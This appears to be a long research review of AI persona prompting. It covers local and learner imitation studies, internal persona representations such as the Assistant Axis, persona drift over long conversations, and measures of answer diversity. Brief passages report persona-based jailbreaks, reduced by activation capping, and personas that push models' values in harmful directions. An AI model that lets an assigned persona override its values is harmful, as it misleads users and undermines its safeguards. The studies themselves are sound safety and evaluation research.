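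Questioners relied mainly on local knowledge, especially recommendations for places to eat, shop or visit. Knowledge of the place came up about three times as often as physical ties such as length of residence, and about one and a half times as often as feelings and relationships. These were their verdicts:

| Partner | Judged local by local questioners | Judged local by nonlocal questioners |
|---|---|---|
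| Local person | 22 of 27 | 15 of 17 |
| Nonlocal person | 10 of 18 | 20 of 23 |
| Model | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

People were good at recognising locals but bad at catching human impostors. Their difficulty with impostors is understandable, because the nonlocals had lived in the area for more than four years on average. Nonlocal questioners accepted almost every human partner but only about a third of the models. The researchers report no significant difference between these rates, but their printed p-value of 6.168 is impossible, and the counts clearly suggest a difference.

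The questioners also had to say whether their partner was a person or a model. They identified 46 of the 60 models, but they also mistook 37 of the 85 human partners for models, so some of their success came from a general readiness to suspect a model.

Many of the models' facts were accurate, but a local also knows how they apply on a given day. One answer included a plan to go to the farmers' market at 12:30, half an hour before it closes. Another included a suggestion to walk the lake loop in the rain, which prompted the response "No one would do the lake loop on a rainy day!" Some answers named popular businesses but none of the places that only residents know. Others lacked personal memories and any sign of attachment to the city. Questioners who judged correctly were more likely to have asked about community and feelings as well as facts.

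The persona instruction may have caused some of these failures. Participants complained of vague answers, and the models had instructions to be brief and to respond vaguely when unsure. A current model with web search could check the market's hours and the weather, but it would still have to invent the memories.

Small imperfections could help a model pass as human. One participant who was talking to a model suspected it was AI because it knew so much, then had doubts because it inconsistently wrote "Midwesterner" and "Mid-West".

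### Imitating a particular writer

Real writing samples contain far more information about style than a persona sentence does. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such samples help models imitate an author. For each author, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, received five samples and a summary of another text, which they had to write in the author's style. The 400 authors were ordinary writers of news, email, Reddit posts and blogs. For comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

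A classifier trained on human writing then judged whether the same person wrote the result and the author's original. The table gives the range, across models, of the share of results it attributed to the author.

| Kind of text | Five samples | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The classifier accepted over 93% of the news articles even when the model had never seen the author's writing, so imitation explains little of the near-perfect result for news. The more likely reason is that journalists cover distinctive subjects, which the model could take from the summary. Samples of the author's writing made a larger difference for email. For blogs, where personal style matters most, the samples doubled the success rate, but about four in five texts still failed.

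GPTZero, an AI detector, classified at least 99% of the human originals as human, but under 1% of the news articles, Reddit posts and blog posts that GPT-4o wrote when given writing samples. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 54% for email and around 20% for each of the other genres. Wang, Tripto and colleagues warn that the detector may be tuned to GPT models, so the gap between the two models is hard to interpret.

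Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text made the author harder to recognise, perhaps because such samples showed less of the author's range. Supplying the first 50 words of the original, or the first fifth if that was shorter, raised the share of blog posts that passed as human from 9% to 22%.

If a model can't write like a particular blogger after seeing five of their real posts, it won't do so when told only "You are a travel blogger". But a persona instruction is usually meant to make the model write like a type of person, which is easier because many different texts would count as successes.

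### Writing like a language learner

A native Korean speaker who writes in English may leave traces of Korean in the grammar. Won and Hu did not ask for such traces in their persona, but other researchers have done so directly.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, had five models play learners of English in interviews. The learners' first languages were Korean, Mandarin, Japanese, Cantonese, Thai, Malay and Urdu. Besides the persona, the prompt described features of the first language and included sample dialogues in that language with English translations. The researchers compared the output with transcripts of real learners, counting eight features such as tense agreement, modal verbs and requests. GPT-4o counted the features, with 84.1% accuracy in a human check.

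The added language information generally brought GPT-4o's dialogues closer to the real learners' for all seven languages, except in their use of numbers and quantifiers. Gao and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared, not whether it was used correctly, so a model could use tenses as often as a learner does without making any of the learner's mistakes.

Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dango*, did count mistakes. They built a small model that learned English roughly as a Japanese student does. They first trained it on Japanese text with most of the English removed, discarding 30% of the documents. After this, it scored about 65% on an English grammar test where guessing scores 50%, while a model trained on the unfiltered text scored 92%. They then taught it English with about 9,000 short lessons explained in Japanese.

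An LLM judge compared Dango's English with essays by Japanese learners, looking at how often seven features appeared and how often they were used incorrectly. Dango resembled the learners more closely than a multilingual model of the same size did, but GPT-5.5 did as well as Dango with only a prompt. GPT-5.5's result is the best evidence that a recent model can imitate a group's writing on instruction. However, the comparison covers only overall rates, and a text can have the right number of article errors in places where no Japanese learner would make them.

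The training data for *StudentSim* (2026) describes individual learners instead of a group. Each profile includes the learner's nationality, level of English and past error counts. One learner's earlier essays had 37 spelling errors, 30 word-choice errors and 17 article errors, and the profile also includes some of the original phrases with their corrections. The prompt "You are a Japanese learner of English" gives none of these proportions, so the model has to supply them.

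### When a rough likeness is enough

Personas do reproduce some differences between groups. The learner studies found this for grammar. Won and Hu found it for advice, though only in comparison with other output from the same models.

Many uses also need much less than a faithful imitation. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) had a model imitate non-native errors to test whether translation systems cope with flawed instructions. Imitating a Polish beginner, the model wrote "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese". Few Poles may spell this way, but the sentence is still a useful test of a translation system. For simplified phrasing, the researchers generated ten candidates for each prompt and level of English and discarded the implausible ones by hand. They found that the rest covered a reasonable range of plausible errors.

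Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also accept some uses, such as pilot studies that supplement human participants or research that would otherwise expose people to distressing material. They object mainly to replacing people whose identity matters to the answer.

A crude imitation of a user can help find a problem, but it can't show how common the problem is. For example, a caricature of an impatient tourist can reveal that a booking assistant fails when the user leaves out the date. Estimating what share of real tourists would run into that failure requires knowing how often they leave out the date.

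### What a persona study should specify

Researchers often don't specify whom their personas should resemble. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies published between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population, and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. In 60%, the personas were used in artificial interactions that real users would be unlikely to have. The review covers only papers from leading AI and language-technology venues with "persona" in the title or abstract, so practice in market research or the social sciences may differ.

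Batzner and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with six parts. Applied to a native-speaker or tourist persona, it would require roughly the following:

- Application: the researchers state the task. Giving advice about a father-in-law, recommending restaurants and imitating a learner's grammar call for different tests.
- Population: "native Korean speaker" becomes, say, adults in Seoul who use English at work, and "tourist" becomes first-time visitors from a named set of countries. Age, education and experience of travel go in if they matter to the task.
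- Data source: the details come from real evidence, such as learners' essays or visitor surveys, and the researchers disclose anything a model invented.
- Ecological validity: the mix of personas matches the mix of real people, and the conversation resembles one they would have. Few tourists introduce themselves to a chatbot with a list of demographic traits.
- Reproducibility: other people can get the code, the full set of personas and enough documentation to repeat the experiment. For a persona instruction, that has to include whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.
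- Generalisability: the researchers compare the persona with existing methods and across groups, and acknowledge their own background. None of the 63 papers had an explicit statement of the authors' background, which would be useful to know if a team with no Korean speakers had decided what sounds Korean.

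## How does a persona take hold, and does it last through a conversation?

Almost everything known about native-speaker and tourist personas comes from reading what models wrote. Researchers can also inspect the internal workings of open models to see what a persona instruction changes before the model produces any text.

A language model passes each token through several dozen layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called activations, and the final list determines the score of each possible next token. A persona instruction can affect the output only by changing the activations.

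### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. They also collected 1,200 answers from the default assistant, using no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

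An LLM judge rated how fully each answer played its role, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't play it at all. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining answers. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes still called itself an AI.

They used principal component analysis to find out how these lists differed. This method treats each list as a point in space and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction with the next most spread at right angles to it, and so on. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the range from the consultant end, but it was far from both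 ends of the other directions. So the largest difference among the characters was how much they resembled the assistant.

The Assistant Axis is a simple subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default assistant − average activations of the fully played roles

Projecting an answer's activations onto this direction shows how assistant-like the model is at that point. But all the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers. Topic and wording probably account for much of the rest.

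To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually adopt while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named Alibaba's laboratory. When it was steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. A persona instruction can therefore change what a model talks about without making it claim a human past.

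The axis seems to exist before post-training. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions, but it was processing answers written by the post-trained version, so some of the similarity could come from the text itself. Steering base models gives better evidence. When Lu and colleagues steered them towards the assistant end of the axis and had them complete "My job is to", the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. This fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects a character the model had already learned.

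### What a role adds to the assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which of the assistant's habits survive inside a role, something an average over a whole answer can't show. They studied a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a few active "features" out of about 65,000. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as dogs or a formal tone. The system prompt was "You are" followed by one of four characters: a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy.

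The model kept much of the assistant persona when it played a character, evidently more than when it wrote a story. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character, including the dog, but in at most 2.2% of samples when the model wrote a story. A feature linked to being an AI was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character.

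At layer 9 of the model's 34 layers, hardly any of the features the roles added concerned tone or subject matter. Tone features were most numerous at layer 17, and features for subjects such as teaching or animals were most numerous at layer 22. This suggests that the model represents a persona's tone and its subject matter partly separately.

Two further features acted somewhat like a switch between the assistant and a character. Suppressing them made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a character. The features were active in 8% and 4% of the assistant's samples but in nearly all of the janitor's, the robot's and the dog's. The teacher, the character most similar to the assistant in style, was the exception, with one of the two active in only 45% of her samples. Native speakers and tourists may be more like the teacher than the dog, but Danilov and colleagues did not test either.

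### Deep and shallow adoption

The Personascope tests measure a similar difference in the model's responses. Berczi and colleagues combined the test items into two scores. Persona-adoption depth, from 0 to 1, measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, including under pressure to drop it. Value drift measures how far the character changes the model's answers to questions with a moral side, mainly in a harmful direction.

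With a persona in the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity, but it answered more often as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training suppresses assigned personas, which is plausible but untested.

On GPT-4.1, a two-sentence system prompt produced an identity at least as deep as the one produced by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the character. A deep identity did not always come with harmful values, since the Marie Curie persona was deep but showed almost no value drift. However, no combination of model, persona and method produced large value drift without a deep identity.

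Most of these scores are based on only eight samples per item, and the personas were famous people and villains with well-known voices. A persona like "a native Korean speaker" has no standard voice for a model to adopt, so its depth could be quite different.

### Drift within eight rounds

The early evidence that personas fade comes from *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds of one message each. To test the persona at a given round, they went back to it, replaced the partner's message with a fixed probe question, and had the chatbot answer again. In one example, the system prompt was "Always reply in French" and the probe asked what to do in London as a tourist. A short program calculated how likely the answer was to be in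 French.

Because the automatic scoring needed personas with checkable results, many of the 100 system prompts were really style instructions or facts to remember. Across 200 random pairings, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds and began to follow its partner's. For example, a chatbot told to speak French might pick up its partner's exaggerated joy.

Li and colleagues proposed an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. For each new token, an attention "head" gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, so as the conversation grows, more tokens share the same total. In one head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They also showed mathematically, for a much simplified model, that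 the model's own text stays close to the system prompt in the space of activations, while new text from a user widens the range of activations.

Split-softmax aims to keep a persona stable by directly raising the system prompt's share of attention. If the share is π, the method replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to compensate. With a share of 10% and k = 0.5, the new share is √0.1, or about 32%. The main alternative was to repeat the system prompt before the user's messages. Both methods kept the persona more stable but somewhat reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later.

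This evidence doesn't prove that fading attention causes drift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that the two occur together. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

### What to put in a reminder

Newer models still drift from their personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,200 conversations of 28 messages with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The system prompt described the persona, a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, the same four models rated the student on an 18-item clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

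With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few signs of ADHD. Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of reminder. One repeated the full persona, and another was a fixed two-sentence prompt to remember it. For the third, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote an instruction about which behaviours to show more or less. Some reminders came at three fixed times, and others only when the score had moved by more than about four points. Each went into a user message labelled "System:", which the software removed after the next reply.

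| Reminder | Timing | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after drift had no clear benefit over sending them on a fixed schedule, and it usually led to more reminders. Repeating the full persona worked slightly better than the short reminder. The effects were brief. With the fixed schedule, scores hardly changed over intervals with a reminder but fell by about five points over intervals without one.

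The tailored instruction's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The model that wrote it received ratings on the same 18 items that determined the final score, so the instruction was partly fitted to the test. Some of the decline may also be realistic, since a real student with ADHD might show fewer symptoms once a conversation moves on from lectures and homework. Without transcripts of real students, it is hard to know how much decline to expect.

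### Drift that does not build up

Two studies of the default assistant suggest that drift depends at least as much on the subject of a conversation as on its length. If length were the only cause, drift should increase steadily as the conversation grows.

Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models under test had no system prompt, so the experiment tested only whether they kept their default persona. They stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when a user was in distress or pressed them about their inner life. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them near the assistant end, while requests to write in a particular author's voice moved them away.

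The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and less on its previous position.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, which leaves activations alone unless they fall too far from the assistant end:

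h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length one and τ is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2v to h, and leaves a position of 6 unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama in this way cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. However, this method protects only the model's default voice. To make a pirate persona last, a developer would need to hold the activations near that persona instead, which the study did not try.

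In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the default assistant in 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat might, after hours of debugging, choose Python and praise the instant feedback. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

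In the longest comparison, which used one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale after the real session than after filler. Across all sessions, the shift appeared by the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Text from an unrelated coding session produced a similar shift, so the cause seems to be the kind of text rather than the history of a particular session. Compaction, in which software shortens the earlier conversation to save space, made almost no difference.

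The size of the effect is uncertain, because five LLM judges ranked the models similarly but disagreed on whether the average across all sessions was a loss or a gain. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly every model. It contained an example of a terse answer and a statement that the model was an AI without preferences, so part of the recovery is just the models following a recent instruction.

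### When models talk to each other

Simulated users and data generators often involve two models in conversation, and there a persona can fail for reasons unrelated to memory. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) generated conversations between a client with a persona and a model that gave advice. They asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again at intervals during it, then converted the answers into embeddings:

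drift at turn t = 1 − cosine(answer before the conversation, answer at turn t)

A score of 0 means the answers match in meaning. The measure works for any persona, but it can't distinguish a client who has lost the persona from one who feels better after good advice.

Their remedy changed only the labels on the conversation history. Before each reply, the software relabelled every earlier message as written either by the model about to reply or by its partner. For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. DeepSeek and Qwen improved by similar amounts on concerns and emotions but by less than 0.01 on motivation.

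The effect on echoing, where one model takes over the other's role, was much larger. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with standard labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. An LLM judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so relying on the judge alone would have understated the fix's effect. Confusion about who wrote which line may explain much of the apparent persona loss in model-to-model data.

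Models influence each other's style even when they have clear roles. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with system prompts that told one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a characteristic end region, different from other models' regions. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. In these conversations between copies, the model's habits became more distinctive over time.

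For debates between different models, Ko and Geiping measured how far each one moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's:

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

In this formula, a is the embedding of the model's last message when it debates itself, b is the same for its partner, and m is the embedding of the model's last message in the mixed debate. A pull of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. In mixed debates, the two models' last messages were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. The models also moved a long way in other directions, so a mixed debate is more than a blend of two styles.

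Models differed in how well they kept their assigned opinions. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, some GPT models told to oppose became more supportive, and Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position. An instruction to oppose something is a weaker test than a full biography, but a persona's opinions are under the same pressure to change.

A persona score can also stay stable because the model barely matched the persona to begin with. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated long public meetings with models playing real officials. When GPT-OSS-120B was given a detailed system prompt, a classifier accepted only 26% of its statements as the right official's, and this figure changed by 2 to 6 points between the first and last tenth of a meeting. For fine-tuned versions, the classifier accepted 51% to 53% overall, and the figure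 changed by 7 to 14 points.

### System prompt or user message?

Lu, Danilov, Li, Leins and their colleagues put the assigned role in the system prompt, while Won and Hu put theirs in the user's message. There is little evidence on how much this placement affects a persona. Ding and colleagues put their reminder in user messages, which requires no access to the system prompt, but the reminder restored the default assistant and did not assign a new character. It also came directly before the question, so its success may be due as much to its position as to the kind of message.

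*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates the effect of an instruction's channel (system or user message) from the effect of its position. The experiment places the same paragraph, meant to persuade a model to abandon a correct answer, at the end of the system message, at the start of the user's message or after the answer options. The first two places are adjacent, so comparing them isolates the effect of channel. Comparing the two places within the user's message isolates the effect of position, which was larger. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a persona, which has to affect a whole answer instead of one choice.

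Whether a long list of rules works better in the system prompt or in the user's message depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared compliance with the same 160 rules for an essay in both places. Moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. If personas behave like rules, an effect found with one placement may be reversed with the other.

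These tests also leave out a practical advantage of putting the persona in the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', so a persona set there should be harder for users to override.

### When the system prompt disappears

A system prompt only helps if the software keeps sending it. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a series of automatic check-ins, known as heartbeats, from its software. It then answered a greeting on Discord by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could message its user there.

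In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the loss of a persona to software that sent the persona when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, while the conversation history stayed complete. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that repeated heartbeats gradually weakened the persona, but could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, even by replaying the original conversation.

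Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault in an experiment. None of the 20 sessions with the persona in every system prompt failed, but 37 of the 40 with the persona only on the first turn did. In the failed sessions, the model referred to Paul as a third party, failed to recognise the chat channel, or replied with the code meant for heartbeats. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and failure was no more common with 15 heartbeats. Restoring the persona at the next message corrected the fault in all ten sessions tested.

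The model sometimes kept the persona for a while after losing the system prompt. When the earlier conversation was a human exchange full of details about Paul, it did not disown him in any of 20 sessions. An automated heartbeat exchange, however, ended the persona. The heartbeat and human exchanges differed in content as well as in who started them, so it is unclear whether automation or the lack of personal detail was the cause.

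Some failures didn't show in ordinary conversation. After a user contradicted the agent, 13 of 37 affected sessions returned to normal chat. Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents, including some from a repeat of the experiment, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the persona in the system prompt did. These counts use categories he revised after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave similar results, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, ten agents without the persona responded normally to a message that didn't mention Paul's name, and then all ten identified themselves as Claude.

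The study covers one model and one software system. The system's own instructions, which gave the model another identity, stayed in place after Paul's were gone, so the study did not test the persona in the history with an empty system prompt. Newer versions of the software send the persona on every turn by default. Developers of other long-running agents can check for the same fault by resuming a session and asking the agent who it is.

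## How alike are a model's answers without a persona, and how is this measured?

Testing whether a persona widens a model's range of answers requires measuring the range without one. Researchers measure this range in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same texts.

### Six measures and four short texts

Suppose a model with no persona responds to four separate requests for a metaphor about time. These answers are invented:

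1. Time is a river.
2. Time is a river.
3. Time is a thief.
4. The hours flow downstream.

Compression ratio, n-gram diversity and self-repetition depend only on wording. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared them with several alternatives and released software that calculates them.

- **Compression ratio** is the size of all the texts joined together, divided by their size after compression. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier appearance, so repetitive texts shrink more and have a higher ratio. Four sentences are too short for gzip, but the calculation is easy to imitate by hand. The texts contain 16 words. If one pointer replaces the second "time is a river" and another replaces the third "time is a", 11 items remain, and the ratio is 16/11 = 1.45.
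- **N-gram diversity** uses runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it divides the number of different runs in the joined text by the total number of runs, then adds up the four fractions. Here the sum is 9/16 + 9/15 + 9/14 + 9/13 = 2.50. A text with no repetition would score 4.
- **Self-repetition** measures how often four-word runs recur in other texts. For each run in a text, it counts the other texts that contain the run. The text's score is ln(1 + the sum of those counts), and the final figure is the average over all texts. The two identical sentences score ln 2 = 0.69 each and the others score 0, so the average is 0.35.
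- **Mean pairwise cosine** is the average embedding similarity over every pair of texts. Suppose the embeddings have only three numbers each: (1, 0, 0) for both river sentences, (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the thief and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the hours. The six cosines are 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.48, with a mean of 0.71.
- **Effective rank** is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings spread out. Principal component analysis gives the share p of the total spread along each direction, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p ln p). In the example, 69% of the spread is along one direction and 31% along another, which gives 1.85. An even split would give 2.
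- **The effective number of ideas** uses the same formula, but p is the share of answers that express each idea. A person or an LLM judge first has to decide which idea each answer expresses. Three of the four answers compare time to flowing water and one compares it to a thief, so the result is exp(−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.75.

Replacing the fourth answer with "Time is a candle" makes the set more diverse in content but less diverse in wording. The effective number of ideas rises from 1.75 to 2.83 because there is a third idea, while n-gram diversity falls from 2.50 to 2.11 because the new sentence reuses "time is a".

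Effective rank can also be misleading because it doesn't measure how far apart the texts are. If all four embeddings moved ten times closer to their average, the mean cosine would rise to almost 1, but the effective rank would still be 1.85.

A variant of the compression ratio detects repeated grammar by replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing, so "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" become identical. In Shaib and colleagues' main test, on news summaries, this variant distinguished models from journalists better than any other score. Published compression ratios need careful reading because a few descriptions invert the fraction, including a sentence in Shaib and colleagues' paper.

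### Longer texts look more repetitive

Length distorts the measures of wording. A long text has to reuse common words such as "the", which lowers its share of different words. It also gives a compression program more earlier text to refer back to, and it contains more four-word sequences that could appear elsewhere.

Shaib and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 news stories. They scored the texts at full length, then cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same story:

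| Text | Average length | Compression ratio, full | Compression ratio, cut | Self-repetition, full | Self-repetition, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 | 6.22 | 2.76 |
| First three sentences of the article | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 4.28 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4's summary | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 3.91 | 2.76 |
| StableLM's summary | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 4.94 | 2.88 |
| Llama-2's summary | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 4.16 | 2.85 |

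At full length, the articles appear more repetitive than their first three sentences, but this difference disappears after the texts are cut. StableLM's summaries are still more repetitive than GPT-4's after cutting, but by much less.

Truncating texts also has a drawback, because it leaves only their openings to compare. Llama-2's compression ratio rose after truncation, perhaps because many of its summaries began the same way.

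A persona that shortens answers, as Won and Hu's may have done, could therefore appear to increase lexical diversity without making the wording more varied. The number of texts has a similar effect, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of texts of similar length. Long answers also make ideas harder to count, since a single answer can contain several.

### One model or a pool of models

The effective number of ideas in two models' pooled answers can't show whether the models differ. If model A always compares time to a river and model B always compares it to a thief, each model has an effective number of 1 and the pool has 2. If both models use each comparison half the time, each model has 2, and the pool still has 2.

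With embeddings, the variety within models and the variety between them add up exactly, provided that every model contributes the same number of answers:

spread in the pool = average spread within a model + spread between the models' averages

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of metaphors written by 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model wrote 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. Spread is the average of 1 − cosine similarity between their embeddings over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself. It averaged 0.191 within a model and 0.341 when all the models' texts were pooled, so differences between models account for the remaining 0.150. Choosing another model would therefore have added considerable variety, at least as measured by embeddings.

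The same calculation works for personas, with each persona taking the place of a model.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of models answering without a persona. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, then selected 100 that human reviewers confirmed were open-ended. The queries included "Write a metaphor involving time" and a request for a short description of a range of iPhone cases.

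Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every query 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

Repetition within a model was measured as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its 50 answers to a query. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Pairs of answers to different queries mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

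They then tried min-p, a sampling method intended to increase diversity. It drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, which allows a higher temperature without producing nonsense. At a temperature of 2, 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61% above 0.8.

Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosines of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Some shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote in their product descriptions. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models come from the same company, which makes the match less surprising.

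Jiang and colleagues also tested similarity between models by finding the 50 answers that were most alike among the 1,250 given to each query. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 could come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. The researchers concluded that different models converge on the same ideas with small changes of phrasing, and warned that this could narrow human thinking as people read more of the output.

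### One river and many rare images

For the prompt asking for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. They described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this claim using 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original study's models, and 750 answers from their own 15 models. For the original answers, a two-dimensional plot preserved only 18% of the variation in the embeddings, so answers that look close together on the plot can be far apart in the full space.

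They also had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and record everything each one compared time to, a check that doesn't rely on embeddings.

| Image of time | Share of the 750 new answers | Share of the 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several images. Among the new answers, 132 offered the user several metaphors to choose from, and all of these came from five of the 15 models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

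The weaver is therefore only one of many minor images, and it is wrong to describe the answers as two clusters. With four out of five mentioning a river, the answers are arguably more uniform than if they had formed two clusters of similar size.

The effective number of ideas depends heavily on how the researchers count them. It was 6.23 across all 750 answers, counting every image when an answer offered a menu of them, and 1.86 across only the answers that gave a single metaphor. In a separate exercise, Claude Fable 5 assigned one idea to each of 100 answers and ignored rare ideas, which gave 1.63.

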